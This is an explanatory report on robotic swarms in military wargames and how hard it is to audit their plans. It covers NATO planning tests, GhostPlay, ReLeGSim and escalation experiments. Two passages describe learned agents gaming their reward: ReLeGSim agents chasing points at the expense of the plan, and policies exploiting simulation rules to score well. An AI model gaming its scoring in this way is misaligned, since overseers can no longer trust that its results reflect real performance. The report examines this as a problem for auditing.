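# Autonomous robotic swarms in military wargames and the difficulty of auditing their decisions

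## What are a robotic swarm, a wargame and a course of action?

A robotic swarm is a group of robots that coordinate with one another. A person gives tasks to the whole group rather than to each robot. For example, a commander might order a swarm to search a stretch of coast for a missing boat, and the robots would divide the coast among themselves. Armed forces now use swarms in wargames, which are simulated conflicts where people make decisions for opposing sides and face the consequences. Armed forces also use software that proposes a plan in seconds. Officers call a plan a course of action while it is still one option among several. The staff are the officers who prepare, compare and check these options for a commander.

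Military staffs have long-established methods for finding flaws in plans their own members wrote, but it is much less clear how well those methods work on a plan that a machine generated for robots whose collective behaviour nobody specified.

### Robotic swarms

Specialists have not agreed on a definition of a swarm. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, offers a working definition of a swarm as several robots that coordinate their actions to work collectively towards a goal. Some experts accept two robots as a swarm, while others want at least forty.

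Where the coordination happens matters more. A hundred drones with a hundred pilots do not make a swarm, however close together they fly, because the pilots do the coordinating. A typical drone light show is not a swarm either. For the 2018 Winter Olympics, the chip maker Intel flew 1,218 drones in formation, but an external computer commanded every one of them and the drones could make no decisions of their own. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli doubt that a display counts as true swarming if each drone follows a pre-planned path, unaware of the others. They add that an outsider who does not know the algorithms can find it hard to tell such a display from a true swarm.

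Each robot in a swarm chooses its next move largely from local information, which its sensors gather from the ground below and perhaps the nearest few robots. The robots may also exchange messages by radio, Wi-Fi or infrared, or they may coordinate without messages, as fish in a school do by following their neighbours' movements. Radio links that work well in a laboratory can be jammed in a conflict, so the robots in a military swarm may spend part of a mission out of contact with one another.

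The program runs separately on every robot, and the group's movement results from many small choices, so no single robot needs to hold the whole plan (though some designs do pass orders through a lead robot). The interaction between robots can produce emergent behaviour, which is group behaviour that is not written into any single robot's rules. For example, each robot in a search might follow two rules: keep fifty metres from its neighbours, and skip ground that a neighbour has already reported as searched. The group may well spread out in a fan, although neither rule mentions that shape. Emergent behaviour can also be unwanted: if the robots also turn back when they lose radio contact, a deep valley that blocks the signal could stay unsearched all day, although no rule excludes it. In 2020 Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method that explains how individual rules relate to the group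 behaviour a designer wants.

A person, called the swarm commander, still gives the swarm its tasks and watches over it. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consider it both impossible and counterproductive to steer each robot in a swarm by hand, so human control has to shift to the group as a whole. Delegated autonomy is the set of decisions that a commander lets the machines make without asking again. In a search, it might include which robot flies where, but not whether to leave the search area.

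### Wargames, simulations and live exercises

Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, which is written for newcomers and has no official NATO standing, lists three essential elements of a wargame: players who make decisions, friction that makes those decisions hard, and consequences that the players must respond to. The friction often comes from an opposing team, but it can also come from scarce resources or missing information. The outcome of the players' moves is decided through adjudication. An expert may judge the result, the players may argue until they agree on one, or someone may use a table or a computer to find it. In a tabletop wargame, for example, one player might send a swarm to search a bay on a map, the other team would respond, and the umpire would announce what the swarm found.

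A simulation is narrower than a wargame. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines a model as a representation of a system or process, and a simulation as the execution of such models over time. A simulation can be entirely manual, but from here on the word means a computer simulation. It can work out the consequences of decisions in a wargame, or it can run without players. Allied Command Transformation says that thousands of automated runs may produce powerful data, but that without human players they are computer analysis, not a wargame. Software may make some of the decisions in a wargame, as long as people make others.

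Not everyone uses the words this way. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) reserves "wargame" for largely manual games and calls fully automated military programs "simulators". It therefore helps to check whether a claim about AI and wargaming refers to games with human players.

A live exercise puts real people in the field with real equipment, so batteries run down and wind blows drones off course. Participants generally have to show that they can follow their training, plans and orders, as Allied Command Transformation points out, whereas wargame players are free to try something new. Each method can still inform the other. Between the world wars, the US Navy used rules from the map games at its Naval War College to improve the umpiring of its manoeuvres at sea, and used live tests of air attack accuracy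 to correct the map games' rules.

One wargame can serve several purposes. During the Second World War a Royal Navy unit used the same kind of game to work out how submarines were approaching convoys and to train officers about to go on escort duty. Wargames can also expose a bad plan. The UK Ministry of Defence recounts a five-month game that Major General J. M. Grierson ran in 1905 about a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British Army across the Channel with 42 vessels in seven days. In the game only 22 vessels were in operation by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. The authorities reworked their mobilisation plans as a result.

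Grierson's game revealed a fault in one plan, which is much easier than proving that another plan will work. Different players make different choices, and chance plays a part, so a single game can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable. Allied Command Transformation warns that wargames are not validation tools by themselves, yet it lists a game designed by its own staff "to validate" a NATO concept on urbanisation.

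### How a staff works through its options

A course of action is one complete option for carrying out a mission that specifies who does what, where, when and with what support. Under NATO's current planning doctrine, *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), intelligence officers first estimate what the opponent could do and pick out the most likely and the most dangerous possibilities. Suppose the mission is to find a missing aircrew with a swarm of search drones. The opponent will most likely jam the radio links occasionally, but the most dangerous possibility might be that it jams them throughout the mission.

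The staff drafts its own options only after that. Small teams sketch several in broad terms, each with its main actions in order, the forces it needs and an outline of who commands whom. NATO encourages imagination and wants the least predictable options that are still feasible. For the missing aircrew, one option might be to send the whole swarm along the last known flight path. Another might be to give each group of drones its own sector, and a third to hold half the drones back until the first half has reported.

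Each sketch must then pass five tests. If it fails any, the staff must adjust or drop it before the commander sees it. The tests below are NATO's, listed under the names more common in the United States, and the examples of failure are invented.

| Test | What the staff asks | A search plan that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | Does it accomplish the mission and comply with the commander's guidance? | It yields an excellent map of the coast and does not look for the crew. |
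| Feasible | Is it possible with the time, space and resources likely to be available? | It needs four hours of daylight, and two remain. |
| Acceptable | Are the likely achievements worth the expected costs? | It saves ten minutes and will probably drop several drones on a village. |
| Distinguishable | Does it differ enough from the other options to show its own strengths and weaknesses? | It is the sector search again, starting from the other end. |
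| Complete | Does it answer who, what, when, where, why and, to a limited extent, how? | It has drones to find the crew and nobody to pick them up. |

The wording varies slightly between forces. NATO calls the fourth test "exclusivity" and, when judging completeness, also checks whether the option conforms to allied doctrine. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, a planning aid for US Marines, defines a complete option as one that addresses all the tasks.

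The commander reviews the sketches that pass, rules some out, perhaps adds one, and sends the rest back for detailed work. The staff checks what forces each phase needs and whether they can arrive in time, and lays the units' actions side by side in a table to expose clashes. Then, if time permits, the staff wargames the options. Players work through cycles of action, reaction and counter-action. After each cycle they stop to assess what happened, a referee determines the conclusions, and scribes note new risks, changes to the option and points where the commander would have to decide.

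Ideally the staff plays every option against both the opponent's most likely and most dangerous moves. The sector search might cope well with occasional jamming but badly with constant jamming, because the staff cannot tell which sectors are clear when drones cannot report. Such results point to risks and opportunities and help the commander and staff picture how the operation would run, but NATO is firm that they do not validate or invalidate an option.

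Last, the staff compares the options, setting out the advantages and disadvantages of each using the same criteria and weights. It rates how well each option meets the commander's selection criteria and how well it held up against the opponent's moves, and it updates its assessment of the risks. The commander decides whether the comparison takes the form of free text, words such as "good" or "bad", scores, or a ranking. The commander then hears the staff's recommendation and may accept an option, modify it, merge it with another or order a new one.

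All this takes people and time. In an emergency, NATO has the commander direct the staff to develop a single option. The staff then has nothing to compare it with, and the test of whether the options differ no longer applies. Software that drafts many options quickly is attractive partly because it could, in principle, let the staff compare options even when time is short.

### What it means to audit a plan

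In this report, auditing a plan means establishing whether it is sound and why it was chosen, well enough to decide whether to accept, change or reject it. A staff can do this before or after the plan is executed.

Most of the staff's procedure is for judging whether an option is sound. They use the tests, the wargame and the comparison to assess whether it would work with acceptable losses. Planners pay less formal attention to the reasons for the choice, but they do not ignore them. NATO wants the commander to explain the rationale for the decision, including its risks. Allied Command Transformation requires players in a wargame to explain their decisions, and the UK Ministry of Defence wants the outcomes of a simulation, and the reasons for them, to be open to scrutiny.

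When officers draft a plan, their colleagues can ask them which options they rejected and what worried them about the one they kept. Their account may be incomplete or a little flattering, but it gives the staff something to check. For example, if the officers chose to start in the north because of a weather forecast that has since changed, the plan should probably change too.

When software produces a plan, the staff can have good evidence that the plan works but no explanation of why it came out as it did. Goecks and colleagues, at the US Army Research Laboratory, trained an "artificial commander" to direct a simulated force. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions repeatedly and shifts towards those that earn a higher score. Training produces a learned policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that no person wrote. The policy significantly outperformed both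 human and doctrine-based baselines without any pre-coded expert knowledge. This is evidence about command software in simulation, not about a staff checking a swarm's plan, but it shows how a plan can work well without an explanation. Older planning programs used rules and constraints that people had entered by hand, and Goecks and colleagues criticise them because every new asset or tactic required long and costly rework. Learning from experience promises to remove that work, but it also removes the written rules in which a staff might have looked for a reason.

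A plan that wins in a simulation still needs to be explained, because it may win only by exploiting the simulation's rules. Goecks and colleagues cite earlier research which found that many of the games used to develop AI have fixed, well-defined rules that AI agents regularly exploit. If the simulated drones never lose radio contact behind a ridge, a learned policy may send the whole swarm behind the ridge and score very well. An officer would reject this plan if they knew it depended on unbroken contact, but they couldn't learn that from the score alone.

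A staff could also read every line of the program on every robot in a swarm, and know why each one turns where it does, but still be unable to predict whether the group will search the valley.

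## How are swarms used in wargames, and what have the games shown?

When a player in a wargame sends a swarm to search a valley, the designers need a way to decide what the drones do and whether they find anything. They can use an umpire, a table and a dice roll, or a simulation that moves each drone separately. Software can also play a whole side, commanding the swarm along with the ships and ground units. Armed forces fly real drones as well, partly to learn what their models should assume.

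All of these methods leave out part of what a swarm does, and the missing part limits what players can learn about delegated autonomy.

### A swarm as a counter on the map

In the simplest kind of game, a swarm is one counter, like a ship or an infantry platoon. The player moves it and the rules determine the result. For example, it might travel six spaces a turn and find a missing boat in its space on a die roll of three or more. This is quick and easy to follow, but the game doesn't model how the drones coordinate. The designer has reduced that to a two-in-three chance. If the swarm misses the boat, the players can't trace the failure to a cause, such as a hill that cut off its radio.

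Turn-based games also leave out the speed of combat. Marine Corps University runs online tournaments for US and allied forces, and one game scheduled for January 2027 has squads, vehicles and drones as units. Players normally take one turn every 24 to 48 hours. They could learn a good deal about where to send drones, but nothing about supervising them in real time.

Designers can study autonomy by writing it into a game's rules. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game at RAND, an American policy research organisation. They changed the rules and combat statistics to include robotic vehicles, some driven remotely and some fully autonomous, and tried to give the vehicles realistic weaknesses, such as vulnerability to jamming. Players then fought a small engagement between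 American and Russian forces, once as a baseline and once with the AI systems.

The remotely driven vehicles had weaknesses that an opponent could easily exploit. Players used them as armed scouts, and often openly as bait, and changed how they used them as they discussed what the vehicles could and couldn't do. These were individual vehicles, not a swarm, so the game provides evidence about how people use robots when no crew is at risk, but not about how robots coordinate.

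### Simulating every robot

An agent-based model includes the coordination between robots. Each simulated robot has its own position, sensors and rules. At each small time step, every robot senses its surroundings, applies its rules and moves. Group behaviour can emerge from these individual actions without being programmed directly, and some of it may be unwanted. *King of the Hill* (Adams and McLennan-Smith, 2023) describes a virtual environment of this sort, in which two rival swarms compete, built to compare ways of organising command within a swarm.

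These models leave out whatever the modellers didn't think to include, perhaps wind or a radio shadow behind a ridge. Many also run without human players.

GhostPlay, a German project, is among the most ambitious examples. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that a research centre of the German armed forces commissioned it in 2021. HENSOLDT (2021), a sensor maker in the project's consortium, said it aimed to develop AI decision-making for tactical operations in a synthetic environment and would run until the end of 2024. According to Defense News' *German military's metaverse promises virtual foes with an AI punch* (2023), the consortium offered it to procurement officials as a way to test drones and counter-drone weapons and find their shortcomings during design.

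*Erfolg braucht Taktik* ("success needs tactics"), by Borchert, Brandlhuber and Schaal of the GhostPlay project, describes their study with the German Army's concept development office of how drones could help helicopters against ground-based air defences. The team modelled a real stretch of Bavaria in high resolution, with its vegetation, buildings and weather. The Army's office supplied the scenarios, and the software learned the tactics for itself. GhostPlay trains attackers and defenders against each other, so the opponent doesn't follow a script and can surprise the designers.

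Borchert and colleagues' clearest result, from more than 1.2 million scenario runs, was that cooperation mattered more than numbers. A swarm of 12 to 16 drones that divided the tasks among themselves was more likely to complete the mission than a swarm of 100 that couldn't. But they publish only a brief summary of their results, so outsiders can't tell how big the difference was or how much it depended on the particular defences.

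The project also produced a new way of searching an area. Drones usually search in parallel strips, like someone mowing a lawn. GhostPlay's software instead starts from prior knowledge of where the hidden object might be, and lowers the probability of each place that a drone has flown over without finding anything. It allows for the chance that the object was there and the drone missed it. Search theory has a standard formula for this step. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that a missing aircrew is in a certain valley, and a probability $d$ that a drone flying over would see them if they were. After a pass that finds nothing, the new probability is

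$$p' = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

If $p$ is 20% and $d$ is 80%, one pass that finds nothing lowers the valley's probability to about 5% and slightly raises that of every other place. The software then plans the drones' paths using the updated map.

A path planned this way looks random to an observer. Borchert and colleagues count this as an advantage because an opponent will find it harder to recognise the search. But an officer checking the plan would be just as puzzled, unless the software also displayed the probabilities.

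Borchert and colleagues write that their results no longer depend on analysts' estimates, which can be biased, because the software computes each scenario and adds up the outcomes. This seems only partly right. A million runs remove the luck of a single run, and a learning opponent removes the need to script enemy moves. But people still wrote the scenarios, modelled the sensors and defined success. An error in that work, such as simulated cameras that detect too much through trees, would affect every run.

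Professional drone pilots flew in the team's simulation to validate one of its flight models, and on 2 May 2024 the team transferred parts of the learned tactics to a real swarm in a live demonstration. The demonstration is encouraging for the tactics it tested, but it can't confirm a comparison between swarms of 16 and 100. A follow-on project, GhostPlay@SEA, will simulate swarms of unmanned boats and aircraft at sea.

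### Software that commands one side

Software can replace a player and command swarms as part of a larger force. The swarm itself may be simple in these games, because the focus is on the software's command decisions.

In the US Marine Corps' Mindgame tournament, people will play against an AI-controlled adversary in scenarios with drone swarms and carrier strike groups, according to *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, October 2026). Active and reserve members of the US military, government civilians and defence contractors could apply. The games use Command Professional Edition, a commercial simulation of modern warfare, over Marine Corps University's online service. Play was due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so there are no results yet.

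The company Strategy Robot developed the adversary. The Marine Corps says the adversary uses computational game theory to generate, evaluate and adapt courses of action during the game, rather than following a script. Game theory is the mathematics of making good choices when the result also depends on an opponent's choices. A program built on it looks for plans that still work when the opponent responds well, whereas a simpler program might look for the plan that does best against one expected move.

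Mindgame should give some idea of how well such software plays against officers, at least within the rules of Command. It will provide much less evidence about auditing, because the players fight the software and are not asked to approve its plans. Afterwards, they will get a review tool with a language model to go over their own decisions.

*Advancing Military Decision Support* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2025) describes ReLeGSim, a simulation that Airbus and the German armed forces built to test a commander's own plan. An officer draws the plan on a map, with routes, positions and objectives for each unit of a battalion. Agents trained by machine learning then carry it out many times from different starting conditions. The software records how often the mission succeeds, how long it takes and what losses result, and it maps where the fighting concentrates. Staff can then compare several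 plans and look for weak points.

The agents trained by trial and error on increasingly hard scenarios, starting with a single attacker and no defenders and ending with up to seven units on each side. Training took 12 days on one graphics card and 60 processors. At each step, an agent chooses a unit, then an action such as moving or observing, then details such as where to move.

Getting the agents to follow the plan was harder than getting them to fight. The developers first gave agents points for staying near the assigned route and deducted points for straying, but the agents often pursued points at the expense of the plan. The scoring code grew to more than 200 lines, and the developers found it difficult to understand and maintain. They had written all of it themselves, so this problem arises before anyone tries to explain what a learned policy has picked up. They then switched to a blunt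 method that worked better, in which the software removes any move that departs from the plan from the agent's list of choices.

That makes the agents more predictable, but it also stops them from leaving their routes to avoid a threat, even where a sensible company commander would. A plan might therefore fail in ReLeGSim because it is bad, or because the agents couldn't make reasonable departures from it. Möbius and colleagues acknowledge more generally that blocking moves can prevent an agent from finding good solutions that involve a temporary deviation.

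They also tried natural language for the agents' commands but gave it up because the number of possible commands became so large that it hindered learning, and too many of the commands were invalid.

ReLeGSim's users can already define a drone swarm as an actor, and Möbius and colleagues intend to extend the system to mission planning for autonomous swarms. But their reported experiments involve ground units at battalion level. The results so far are evidence about planning software, and it's unclear how much they apply to a group of robots that make their own choices.

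In November 2025 the US Air Force asked industry for wargame systems in which AI agents represent "every entity" and respond to events on their own in real time. The agents would play against each other, against people or alongside people. If "every entity" is meant literally, each drone in a swarm would have its own agent, and so would the officer commanding the swarm. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reported on 30 November that the service plans to use the same AI tools for the American side and the adversary. At an event of the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, Eliahu Niewood, who heads the department's studies and analysis division, suggested that "personas" of commanders and operators might help bring the fog of war into games.

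Some evidence counts against personas, although it is now old. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same crisis game to 214 national security experts and to three OpenAI language models that simulated teams of experts. The models chose much as the people did on some of the 21 possible actions but differed systematically on others. Changing the simulated players' characters made no significant difference, even when the instructions described them as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. The simulated players also agreed with one another far too readily. The newest of the three models was GPT-4o, and current models are much more capable, so the test is worth repeating before anyone relies on personas or dismisses them.

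### Trials with real drones

Field trials provide data that a model can't generate, such as how often drones drop out and how far their radios reach over real terrain. But they are expensive to repeat and usually involve few drones.

The British Army now has a test bed of eight collectively controlled drones. Dstl, the UK's defence science laboratory, tested two industry designs, then passed the test bed to Army operators. By September 2026 the Army had completed eight weeks of experiments, with more planned for 2026 and 2027. Dstl says the trials let the Army judge whether the drones could complete representative battlefield tasks, but doesn't say what the Army concluded. Eight drones are too few to count as a swarm by the strictest definitions.

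The Pentagon's broader Swarm Forge programme brings companies and military operators together at events called Crucibles and gives selected companies contracts to continue. Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, reported that 25 companies, chosen from a record 133 submissions, would take part in Crucible 2 in Florida from 22 to 26 June 2026, some to demonstrate their systems and others only to observe. The report predates the event, so it is evidence of the programme's scale but not of how well the swarms worked.

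Some German trials have gone from simulation to flight. The Next Web's *Drone swarms edge closer to battle after successful tests in Germany* (2024) describes tests by the drone maker Quantum Systems, which trained a controller by reinforcement learning and then flew it in Bavaria for the German armed forces. The company said the swarm carried out its missions reliably even when individual drones failed completely, and that it worked under radio interference. If so, the simulation was good enough for those conditions, though military staff would still want to know which conditions the company didn't test.

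### What changed when officers delegated more

The most direct comparison of two levels of autonomy comes from a board game. Oskarsson, Svenmarck and colleagues ran four workshops at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, described in *Consequences for Command and Control of Semi-Autonomous Systems for Mechanized Warfare*. Three to seven officers from the Swedish Land Warfare Centre and four or five researchers attended each workshop. The officers completed two rounds of planning, play and review, then held a final discussion. The counters included small drones, ground robots and crewed vehicles, so the game represented a mixed force rather than a swarm.

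One workshop compared what ground robots can do now with what they might do later. In the first game, a robot could move to a position, search an area and fire on command. In the second, it could also handle different kinds of terrain, search relative to the company's position, move along a path undetected and carry out earlier commands.

The differences were small. The officers questioned where the robots positioned themselves and how they would prioritise targets. They likened autonomous targeting to a loitering munition, a weapon that circles an area before it attacks. They found it hard to predict how the extra autonomy would affect command. They also wanted the robots to support the combat techniques they already used.

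Autonomy may make more difference than these games showed. Few officers took part, and they played the more autonomous version second, after learning from the first game. The board may also have hidden the difference, because a person has to move each counter at either level of autonomy and will probably move it sensibly, so even the less capable robot benefits from human judgement. Officers would see much more clearly what they had delegated if a real robot misread the terrain.

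The workshops were more informative about workload. Oskarsson and colleagues considered placing the robots under a platoon, a company or a battalion, but the commander at every level would already have a heavy workload. One answer was a separate command vehicle for the robots. The commander would give its operator general orders, like those given to any other platoon commander, and the operator would handle the details. It remained unclear who should have the right to make which decisions, which is the central question of delegated autonomy.

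A much larger Finnish experiment suggests that orders can be a weak point. In *Defining Autonomous Functionalities of Narrow Artificial Intelligences*, Andersson, Laine and Okkonen (2025) ran a computer simulation with 470 people, most of them conscripts. In 44 of the 48 scenarios, a platoon with 16 ground robots defended itself against a full company. The other four had no robots, for comparison. In half of each group's scenarios, hidden officers controlled the robots, which appeared to be autonomous. This "Wizard of Oz" method lets researchers study how people would use an AI that doesn't exist yet.

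The hidden officers could understand context as well as any human, but they still struggled because the orders they received were often incoherent or ambiguous. Such orders would normally have required a clarifying question, which takes time. Operators and observers concluded that even an AI with human understanding would need orders in a strict format. To order a search, a hurried soldier would type "check the woods", but a strict format might require the soldier to name the robots, the area, the task and the limits on what the robots may do without asking.

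Operators also found it hard to watch several robots at once, and several times chose one that was badly placed for the task. They thought a swarm function would help because the group could then select which robot to send. Andersson and colleagues also suggest dividing the map into zones that limit the machine's autonomy: in one it may act alone, in another it has to ask, and in a third it may not act or even enter. However, swarm control was not the main focus of the experiment, and the people acting as the AI didn't coordinate like a swarm.

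The conscripts mostly felt neutral or positive about the robots, and some said they felt safer with robots ahead of them. But a commander can't judge from these reactions whether the conscripts' trust was justified.

### Does machine speed cause escalation?

Speed is one of the main attractions of autonomous systems, but some researchers fear that it could turn a crisis into an unintended war. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) draws on a wargame with AI and autonomous systems in which the systems' speed did lead to inadvertent escalation. Players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy during the conflict to signal resolve and commitment.

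Those two findings are worrying together. Suppose two countries have drones over a disputed strait, and one raises its drones' autonomy to show the other government that it's serious. This also changes what the drones will do if another aircraft comes too close, and they may act before either government has discussed the message. If they attack, the other side has to guess whether a person ordered it. RAND adds that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals meant to calm things down.

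RAND calls the study exploratory, and a single game can't show how likely such escalation is. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, later criticised this whole body of work. Its *Algorithmic Stability* says that claims about AI and escalation rest on literature reviews, alternative scenarios and illustrative wargames, and that nobody has tested them.

CSIS ran two games in 2023 as a randomised experiment. The 29 players all had at least ten years of national security experience. They acted for a fictional nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear rival. Players received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities in half the experiment and did not know those capabilities in the other half. Both halves ran for three rounds and were otherwise the same. The designers had fixed the rival's moves in advance so that the crisis always got worse.

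In the opening round, the two groups showed no statistically significant difference in how forcefully they responded or how they judged the risk of nuclear escalation. But when the rival launched widespread conventional strikes in the last round, players who didn't know its AI capabilities chose a significantly more aggressive conventional response. They reasoned that a stronger response would make up for what they didn't know.

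CSIS takes the results as evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory. I think that conclusion is too strong as a response to RAND, because no machine in the CSIS game acted faster than a person could follow.

The rival's moves were scripted and the players had time to discuss each one, so the experiment could not have produced an accident caused by speed. With only 29 players, a real difference could also have gone undetected. The experiment does support a narrower worry, that uncertainty about an opponent's software can make people use more force.

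Lamparth and colleagues tested something closer to delegation. Their 214 experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president in a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait and recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly told some teams that the weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and varied its crew's level of training. In the second move, the president used the weapon whatever the team had advised, and a misfire killed members of China's maritime militia. The teams then had to respond to China, which either escalated or tried to preserve the status quo.

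China's behaviour affected the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no statistically detectable effect. With roughly a dozen teams for each combination of accuracy and training, a modest effect might have gone undetected. Even so, the result is some evidence against the expectation that people delegate more to more reliable machines. The misfire happened in every game by design, so it is not evidence of how often such weapons fail.

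Breaking Defense reports that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Hoover Institution ran another tabletop game, on how uncrewed craft could avoid collisions with Chinese ones. The expert participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols even if China refused to agree to them, or agreed and then ignored them. CNAS (2024) proposes such measures mainly to avoid dangerous incidents between the two countries. The game records what experts thought would be prudent, but doesn't measure how much the protocols would reduce the risk.

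Autonomous weapons might also make leaders more willing to start a war. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* examines this with a mathematical model, with no players, in which two major powers confront each other over a third country. The results suggest that autonomous weapons could make war somewhat more likely by improving the chances of success, lowering the economic costs or increasing the political benefits of fighting, although none of these effects is guaranteed.

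The speed of autonomous systems could plausibly cause inadvertent escalation, but this idea has been poorly tested. This happened once in RAND's game. The two newer experiments put people under pressure from an unfamiliar technology, but neither had two sets of fast machines reacting to each other while their commanders tried to keep control.

### Do the games only return their designers' assumptions?

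Nobody has fought a large war between swarms, so designers have to guess how swarms would behave, and a game's outcome may reflect that guess. For example, if the rules make autonomous vehicles hard to jam, players will find that autonomous vehicles are better than remotely driven ones. If the modellers let drones share information perfectly, a cooperative swarm will beat a larger one that doesn't cooperate.

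The results also depend on who plays. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier research on US military efforts to replace human players with computer models. Play became more "rational", but it also involved more use of nuclear weapons. If designers had recorded only the outcomes, they might have mistaken an effect of the software for a fact about nuclear crises.

Defenders of wargaming reply that games are meant to show how people make decisions, not to predict outcomes. Writers in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and strategy, argue that wargame data is fundamentally human data and that much of its value lies in how players decide. By this standard, RAND's tabletop game was useful even though its combat results depended on invented statistics, because the players' arguments about which limitations a commander would accept could still help engineers decide what to build.

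The reply is good for games with human players, and it applies to most of the findings on escalation. The CSIS players' reasons for hitting harder are informative even though their rival followed a script. The reply doesn't help much with GhostPlay or ReLeGSim, because their users want to know which swarm or plan will do better. For that, the assumptions have to be right, or at least the conclusion has to hold when someone changes them. War on the Rocks has also published a proposal for more experimental games, with controlled variables, many repetitions and AI players that researchers have calibrated.

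Swarms also pose a unique problem for wargames, because players can question a decision only if someone makes it during the game. In a real swarm, much of where each robot goes depends on rules that engineers wrote, or training that they ran, long before the mission.

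## How does a swarm arrive at a course of action?

Robots in a swarm may follow simple rules about their neighbours, bid for tasks in an auction, vote, or follow a learned policy. A language model may also write a plan for the whole group before takeoff. When a swarm searches an area, these methods can look much alike from the ground, but they leave very different records. Staff can look up which drone won each area in an auction and with what bid, whereas a swarm following neighbour rules may leave only a record of its flight paths.

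### Who decides within the swarm

Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, describes four command structures, which run from one central planner to no planner at all.

| Structure | How a swarm would divide a coast to search | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Every drone reports to one planner, which sends each drone its own task. | It can settle on a good plan quickly. | It needs a lot of bandwidth, and detailed orders can fail when conditions change. |
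| Hierarchical | "Squad" leaders each direct a few drones and take orders from a higher controller. | It also plans quickly, and the leaders are closer to events. | Reports and orders still have to travel up and down. |
| Consensus | The drones exchange messages and settle the matter by vote or auction. | It can work over low-bandwidth links. | Agreement may take several rounds. |
| Emergent | Each drone reacts to its neighbours, or to traces they leave. | It can work without any direct messages. | The best solution may take a long time to appear, and individual moves are hard to predict. |

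A central planner can settle on a plan for the whole coast sooner than a swarm can, because it doesn't have to wait for many drones to adjust to one another. But a drone that makes its own decisions can react sooner to what is in front of it. If it meets a fog bank, it can turn at once, while a centrally controlled drone has to report the fog and wait for an order.

Decentralised swarms are also harder to disable. An opponent who hijacks a central planner may gain control of every drone, but without such a planner they can only disable parts of the swarm. Decentralised swarms are less predictable, however, because a commander can't necessarily know in advance what a particular drone will do. These are an analyst's arguments, not test results, though later experiments on auctions support some of them.

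Scharre expects that the best swarms will mix the structures. A swarm might use a central planner while its radio links are good and fall back on local decisions when they fail. The central planner can save every report it received, option it scored and order it sent. But once the links fail, any record is scattered among the drones, some of which may not come back.

### Rules about neighbours

In 1987 the computer graphics researcher Craig Reynolds showed that three rules are enough to make simulated birds flock. Separation steers each bird away from neighbours that are too close. Alignment steers it towards its neighbours' average speed and direction, and cohesion steers it towards their average position. A drone can follow the same rules if it can detect the nearest few drones.

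At each time step, the drone's program turns each rule into a push in some direction and adds the pushes together:

$$\Delta v = w_s S + w_a A + w_c C$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the change in the drone's velocity, and $S$, $A$ and $C$ are the pushes from separation, alignment and cohesion. The designer chooses the three weights. A large separation weight $w_s$ spreads the group out, which helps in a search until the drones lose sight of one another. A large cohesion weight $w_c$ keeps the drones close together.

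Two drones can show how a group pattern arises from such rules. Suppose separation pushes them apart with strength $2500/r$ and cohesion pulls them together with strength $r$, where $r$ is the gap between them in metres. The two forces balance when $r$ is 50, so the drones settle 50 metres apart, although neither rule specifies that distance. An engineer can work this out on paper for two drones, but will usually have to run a simulation for twenty, each with several neighbours and a hill in the way.

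Animals can also coordinate through marks they leave in their surroundings, as termites do when they build a mound. Biologists call this stigmergy. Drones can imitate it with a shared digital map, on which each drone marks the ground it has searched. Scharre suggests that a commander could steer a swarm the same way, by placing simulated scents that attract or repel the drones.

A drone can log all three pushes at every step, and this log fully explains each of its turns. But twenty drones updating ten times a second for half an hour produce 360,000 entries. If the swarm searched the north end of the valley first, no entry will record that decision, because no part of the program made it.

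### Auctions

In an auction, each robot works out how much of its resources a task would take and bids that amount, and the lowest bid wins. The survey *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots* (2022) explains that one robot may act as auctioneer, or the robots may settle on a winner among themselves.

Suppose drones A, B and C have to search areas 1, 2 and 3, one each. Each drone's bid for an area is its flight time there in minutes.

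| | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Drone B | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Drone C | 9 | 6 | 7 |

In each round, every drone that still needs an area announces its lowest bid for the remaining areas, and the lowest of these bids wins.

1. A announces 4 for area 1, B announces 5 for area 1, and C announces 6 for area 2. A takes area 1.
2. B announces 7 for area 2, and C announces 6 for area 2. C takes area 2.
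3. Only area 3 remains, so B takes it for 8.

The total is 4 + 6 + 8 = 18 minutes.

Now suppose a headwind raises A's flight time to area 1 from 4 minutes to 6. A's lowest bid is now 5, for area 2, while B still bids 5 for area 1. These bids tie for lowest and are for different areas, so both win. C takes area 3 for 7. All three drones have changed area, and the total has fallen to 5 + 5 + 7 = 17 minutes even though the headwind made one flight longer.

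The headwind didn't affect the 17-minute plan, in which no drone flies from A's position to area 1. That plan was available from the start, but no drone could identify it because, in the first auction, A never announced its 5 minutes for area 2 and C never announced its 7 minutes for area 3. A saved one minute by taking area 1 instead of area 2. The auction didn't account for the effect on the other drones: B had to fly three minutes more than in the better plan, and C one minute less.

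The change is also abrupt. Every drone keeps its area if A's cost for area 1 rises to 4.9, but every drone changes area if it rises to 5.1. An officer comparing the two plans might look for a major event that explains the difference, when the only cause was a slightly stronger wind.

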